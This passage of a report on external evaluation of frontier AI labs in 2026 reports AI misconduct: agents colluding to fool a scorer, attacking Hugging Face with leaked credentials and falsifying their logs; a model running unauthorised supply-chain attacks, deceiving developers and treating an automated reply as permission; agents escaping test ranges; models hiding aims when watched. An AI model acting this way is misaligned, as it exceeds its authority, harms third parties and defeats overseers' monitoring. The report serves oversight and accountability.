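A good deal of evidence supports this. METR needs developers' models, data and staff time, and any developer can refuse to provide them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that experts were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. METR admitted that its need for good relationships had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. Its stated policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. It does so in its account of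 the pilot, but readers still have to guess the size of any bias.

The best counter-evidence comes from the same month. On 8 May, eleven days before the *Frontier Risk Report* appeared, METR published its finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about automated research. Anthropic kept working with METR, and by August was giving it far more internal data than before. One company's behaviour cannot settle the matter, especially since METR had agreed in May that the risk itself was very low.

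The companies' needs also changed during the year. By October, according to NDTV, AI companies were presenting external evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. A developer that makes this argument needs an evaluator the public believes, and one that always approves is of little use. The reader's objection therefore fits the spring of 2026 better than the autumn. It still has some force, because a developer could choose an evaluator other than METR.

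### METR's proposal for informing the public

In October 2026, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* identified three areas where the public needs more evidence and proposed that developers work with METR to produce and share it.

The first area is alignment. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding signs of worse misalignment. This would address two weaknesses of the pilot, in which METR depended on companies to volunteer incidents and to describe their training accurately. The second area is control, or whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The third is how much AI is speeding up capabilities progress inside the company.

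According to NDTV, METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews could show whether employees agree with their employer's answers. In its first Anthropic review, METR managed to check this with only one person. Timely publication is important because an assessment of internal models goes out of date quickly. METR published the pilot's findings about two months after the assessment window closed, and by then it expected the risk to grow substantially in the months ahead.

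METR published its proposal during a dispute over who controls what outside reviewers can publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. The day after METR published its proposal, Anthropic announced that METR staff were working inside the company under terms that gave Anthropic no veto over their findings on risk.

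A few weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued for going further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies is premature. An auditor normally checks structured claims against an agreed standard, but AI companies do not make such claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and there are no settled methods for testing such claims. Even a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. If the science is this immature, one evaluator's verdict is not worth much by itself, and other researchers need to see the evidence so they can argue about it and improve the methods.

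This challenge applies to METR's own practice as well as to the companies. Readers can learn from a redaction statement whether missing evidence affected METR's conclusions, but the statement does not help a researcher who suspects that METR misinterpreted the evidence.

### The second exercise

METR had tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. The next exercise on its list ran from August to October and appears to be the work behind its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR covered only Anthropic this time, and tried to measure how much AI was accelerating the company's research, the third area in its proposal, instead of examining rogue deployments.

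| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main evidence | METR's tests of internal models; private information from each company | Anthropic's internal data; about 15 staff interviews |
| What the company could redact | Non-public information about itself | Any non-public information in the report |
| What METR told readers about redactions | Only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions | That Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with descriptions of all the important redactions |

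Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors) reproduces METR's summary of what it received. The material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, computing use, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the company's best informed on the subject.

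The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR's opening statement on redactions does not mention a right of silent exit, which would have worked differently in a single-company review anyway. An evaluator can still publish a report that looks complete after one of four companies withdraws, but has nothing to publish if the only company does.

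METR submitted a private report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the pilot, readers had only METR's assurance that it had disclosed any important omissions. This time a great deal was missing, but readers could at least see how much from the table.

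METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

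Much of the acceleration came from models that the public could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. According to Zvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that difficult to defend, so the private data changed the answer to the main question. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the data.

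AI's own contribution to the speed-up is harder to determine. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true, a doubling in the pace of progress would be surprisingly small. METR found such reports hard to interpret, and informal Slack polls are a weak way to measure productivity.

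METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so readers cannot check it. This is probably the most consequential gap in the public version, because whether progress speeds up further depends largely on the bottlenecks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team.

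The exercise also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but it would have given readers the wrong idea of how close Anthropic was to a twofold speedup, and only someone with the private version could have pointed this out.

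METR followed this up in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. Cotra, after reading the main assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". These findings were awkward for Anthropic to permit in the month it planned to go public.

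Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that fully explaining the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a stronger argument than a plain appeal to trade secrets, since METR was examining what competitors would most like to copy. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions it justifies. McCandlish said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

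More people could see the evidence without everything being published. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would give the evidence to people with the power to act on it, but not to the independent researchers whom Cotra wants to include.

Anthropic's terms with METR still varied between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR under an older agreement, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they expected different terms in future. McCandlish likewise said that the study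 of acceleration was separate from Anthropic's newer commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

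## Evaluators working inside the company

In its document reviews and its four-company assessment, METR depended largely on what the companies chose to send. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have much the same access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents as an employee, and they usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, makes a detailed case for the practice. By the time it came out in September, outsiders had worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and inside OpenAI for six days.

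### What evaluators can learn on site

A developer can build a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders to test. But staff keep changing the models, tools and permissions in the real one, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that the copy still matches. Evaluators inside the company can attack the real system and follow an alert to see whether anyone acts on it.

Staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as where a safeguard is weak. Evaluators who attend meetings can see whether decisions about incidents follow the written procedure. They can compare the company's records with what employees tell them, notice what is missing and ask for it. Remote evaluators can ask too, but Charnock and colleagues expect these requests to go more smoothly on site, especially when the material is sensitive.

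Some evidence disappears before a model is finished. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which it wrote that it might be facing a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs that a model is covertly pursuing its own aims can increase during training and then vanish from its written reasoning, because the model no longer needs to spell them out or has learned to word them innocently. An evaluator who sees only the final version may therefore find nothing wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them.

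Working on site can also be safer for the developer. Deep remote access means sending login credentials over the internet, where attackers can steal them. Attackers stole one of METR's keys in March. On site, evaluators can use company laptops and leave the files behind. However, they may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work, and the company cannot take back what they remember.

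### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat a subset of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and that staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout.

Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had reviewed from documents earlier that month. Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses by the time METR published its account, including one within a day of hearing about it. The exercise also gave Anthropic records of agents carrying out covert attacks and a few ideas for further attacks.

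METR said that one of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best direct evidence that evaluators working on site can find weaknesses that document review would miss. METR's document reviewers had read a description of many of the same systems, but they probably could not have found that weakness by reading more carefully.

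METR gave Anthropic its full findings privately and omitted sensitive information from the public version. Some findings first appeared in METR's cross-company report in May. Withholding details of weaknesses that an attacker could use seems reasonable, but it leaves readers unable to judge how serious the weaknesses were. METR's account also describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix them.

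### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The second case began with an accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents given these tasks often looked for ways to cheat.

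On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents started leaving messages in a store of software packages that the others could reach. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to fool the program that would score them. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

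According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first misbehaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

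OpenAI then invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, to investigate. They agreed terms on 29 July and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. It answers seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the question of whether the benchmark had contributed.

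OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had compiled by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way could easily miss agents that used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators traced 100 random messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, some of whom explained how the company had compiled the data.

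The extra data substantially changed the report, and the investigation changed the accepted explanation of the attack. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tests. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. Some agents had also learned to falsify parts of their activity records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. This matters to anyone who relies on such records to monitor agents, and Hugging Face could not have found it in its own logs.

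### What the investigators could not do

The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They could request data but not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits over the six days. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

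The narrow scope probably mattered more than any of these practical problems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from that week. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry. The question of a wider pattern looks especially important because California later claimed that the attack was only one of many losses of control at OpenAI.

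OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators marked one redaction, about how the main model was trained and used, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. These were generous powers for a company under investigation, although the published report is unflattering. The report also describes its own limitations much more clearly than developers usually describe theirs.

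### Terms for longer assessments

In both cases, the company and the evaluators worked out the terms for a single exercise. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay continuously, with terms agreed before they arrive. A developer that commissions reviews one at a time can choose moments when it expects good results, and findings go out of date as its systems change. Continuous access costs both sides more, and qualified evaluators are scarce. For areas that nobody has yet tried to assess this way, Charnock and colleagues accept shorter reviews as a temporary step.

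The central requirement is parity of access, meaning that evaluators should see what the developer's own risk assessors see or, for work on a model's aims, what its senior alignment researchers see. This avoids having to list every useful document in advance, and makes it harder for a developer to claim that access is impractical when its own staff already have it. Evaluators should also be able to request more access as new questions come up. The developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give to the evaluators.

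In return, evaluators would agree to be vetted, work on company devices and let the company log their activity. The agreement would also restrict what they could copy and how long they could keep it. Lawyers could review the evaluators' notes before the notes leave the building. But evaluators are unlikely to write freely about a company that will read their notes first, and Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over notes could undermine the evaluators' independence.

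Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job at a competitor, to protect the developer's secrets. A similar wait before joining the developer itself would remove a reason to go easy on a possible future employer. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. But such rules make an already small profession less attractive.

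The developer would promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, or for using the agreed process to report what they found. This promise is called a safe harbour. The agreement should also preserve any legal right to blow the whistle.

A safe harbour binds only the developer, and a court can still order someone to hand over documents. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that Capital One, an American bank, produce a report it had commissioned from a security consultant after a data breach. A developer might likewise fear that an evaluator's notes, or the unredacted records it shares for a review, will be used as evidence against it. This fear is plausible, since California is already suing OpenAI.

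Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about any such demand, if the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. These steps may keep trade secrets from the public, but they would not keep damaging evidence from an opponent in court. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments can therefore expose well-intentioned developers to legal risks that others avoid by refusing to take part. They think developers will largely have to accept this, because an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would not reassure anyone.

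### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whether or not others did. He promised the evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. Anthropic could redact some kinds of sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

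Within five weeks, Anthropic had done much of what it promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR's employee-like access, which no other evaluator has, as the top level of a three-level system. At the bottom level, evaluators such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, conduct limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.

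OpenAI had already given outsiders access again after the Hugging Face investigation. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out its agreements with four assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details of Apollo's terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

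| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data and models needed to test agreed claims, for agreed periods |
| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
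| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI considers infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |

OpenAI's other agreements differ from the one with Apollo. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That makes it closer to a contractor than an outside check, though it will publish some of what it learns.

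In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would probably discourage an employee with a serious complaint about the company.

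Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction has some justification, since an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. But it gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish what it learns from employees, and access to that information is one of the main reasons evaluators work inside a company. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

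OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that developers signed in late September, without mentioning the pledge. The criticism seems fair, because someone who can speak only to approved staff about agreed subjects does not have ordinary employee access.

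At the end of November, an embedded team was working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to several narrower pilots. Apollo had not said when its pilot would begin.

### Familiarity and capture

People who share an office with the staff they assess may come to like them, adopt their assumptions or hope to work with them later. Regulators call this capture when it leads an overseer to serve the interests of those it oversees. Closeness can also affect the evidence because, as Charnock and colleagues note, employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators cannot see.

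METR had close ties to the AI industry before it had desks at Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR could not meet the independence standards for financial auditors, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated someone at the audited company. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It does not depend on developers' fees, but this financial independence does little to reduce the influence of friendships.

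METR's record so far is somewhat reassuring. Its staff found weaknesses at both companies, and it has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence. But none of this work involved an evaluator who had spent years inside a single company, so it provides little evidence about how familiarity affects evaluators over time.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators or having colleagues outside the developer review their findings. Rotation wastes the evaluators' knowledge of the company's systems, and METR has few people who could take over. Outside review conflicts with Anthropic's security rules. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also excludes the colleagues best placed to notice if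 the team has become too trusting. Anthropic could give one or two METR reviewers access to the evidence without placing them in its offices.

At this stage, the evidence gained from working inside the company seems worth the risk of capture, because an independent outsider with no access may still miss most of what matters. This judgement depends on evaluators being free to publish and to describe how the company limited their work. Apollo Research calls the freedom to describe these limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

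Gyges also objected, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, that METR had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The October terms answer part of this objection by letting METR publish its conclusions about risk without Anthropic's approval, but METR still cannot order Anthropic to fix anything. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks, and whom the banks cannot remove, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

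## Voluntary testing by government institutes

Unlike bank examiners, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

The UK set up AISI in 2023, within what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US set up its AI Safety Institute the same year, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

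The US centre has much less funding than AISI. AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff.

### How an institute gets an unreleased model

A developer first makes a voluntary agreement with the institute. The US centre announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta, which had given METR access to its internal models that spring, was not among the five, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer now took part.

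These agreements let the centre test models before and after release, and do other research on them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some covered advanced models that were still unreleased.

Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. A public model normally has filters that block requests for help with, for example, a cyberattack. If a tester asks such a model to break into a network and it fails, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filters stopped it. Removing the filters resolves this ambiguity, but it also means the centre holds a more dangerous model than the one available to the public.

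The centre's 2025 mandate was to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified testing lets officials compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons, which is probably their main advantage over METR or Apollo Research. However, they can publish little of what they learn this way.

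Developers can use the testers' findings to fix their models but are not required to, and NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". Developers also publish some of the findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by the US centre. The US centre may have found vulnerabilities and reported them privately, but the public cannot check.

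AISI works on similar voluntary terms. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. In July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, so its work extends beyond testing models before launch. It also publishes far more than the US centre, usually as a blog post with a technical report.

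### What AISI published about GPT-6 Astra

AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example of how much a government tester can say about a model it received early. An accident that summer influenced the design of the test.

AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. According to its disclosure of the accident, it did 122 runs across seven models. Some agents left the range and acted against real people and organisations. In its own account, OpenAI counted 19 such events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest another company's models. It pointed out that AISI had given the agents live internet access and disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking.

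Developers therefore had reason to worry about how safely AISI handled their models. But one company told Axios that it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more about the incident (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). AISI began building controls to restrict agents' internet access, along with live monitoring to detect and block malicious agents.

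AISI tested Astra using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so that none of Astra's actions could affect a real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without intervention. It instructed Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched for attacks on targets outside the test.

AISI was most concerned about supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

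Unclear instructions might have caused some of this, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

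These results contradicted the impression OpenAI had given at the launch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI had said Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's simulations, Astra did worse than Sol. The two sets of tests may well have measured different things, so both results could be accurate. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have got the wrong idea of how Astra behaves in general. Socket, which sells software security, noted that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement but described them in the system card.

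AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. This order of events is convenient for a developer, because it gave OpenAI time to consider such findings and describe them in its own words before the public saw AISI's full account. It also meant that outsiders did not have the fuller evidence in time to use it in arguing about whether OpenAI should release the model.

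AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. It said it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, and that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it. AISI added that developers may also need sandboxes and monitoring, which could become less reliable as models improve. AISI told readers a good deal about how the model behaves without having to reveal how OpenAI built it.

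AISI does not seem to have lost its access because of the report. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it tested a newer OpenAI model with the cyber safeguards disabled. So at least one developer kept working with a government tester that had published unflattering results about its flagship model. This is only one case, and OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate in the months after the Hugging Face attack. A company under less scrutiny might have reacted differently.

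### How the US centre stopped publishing

The US centre also used to publish assessments of models. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing them while they implemented a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The Journal's sources said one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to play a bigger role in testing. The centre kept evaluating models internally.

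The administration had also made the centre take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST had already emailed the text to subscribers, so the removal hid very little, but it was a sign that the centre had little control over its own public statements. In April, the White House had removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months.

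The Journal's account does not suggest that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI and other companies told officials that it was important to preserve the centre's power, and AP reports that OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some developers evidently preferred a technical body they knew, even one that published its findings, to a review run by security officials. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry that those officials would judge a model too risky and slow its release.

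One joint finding came out after the halt. In July, AISI published an assessment, done with the US centre, of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The two institutes found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Washington could easily allow the release because it did not require an American developer's permission or embarrass an American company.

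The administration's plans for testing are also hard to examine. It has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before deployment, in which the US centre plays a role. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director.

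Individual test results may need to stay secret because they could help an attacker or expose a company's methods. Those reasons seem less likely to apply to every document about how the framework operates. Outsiders need to know who receives a model, what the testers check and what happens if they find something serious, and this can be explained without revealing anything about a particular model.

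In late September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which President Trump presented as "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these terms involves giving a model to the government. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to AP. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would play if officials also encouraged the companies to hire their own evaluators.

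Meanwhile, the White House was taking closer control of the centre. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to a Reuters summary of the report, carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official said coordination problems had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

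Critics told AP that political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought the centre could gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen. The centre is poorly placed to resist pressure because it has no permanent basis in law and no permanent director, but it also had little influence where it was. Because the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would struggle to notice if anyone changed its findings.

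### The dispute over British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access.

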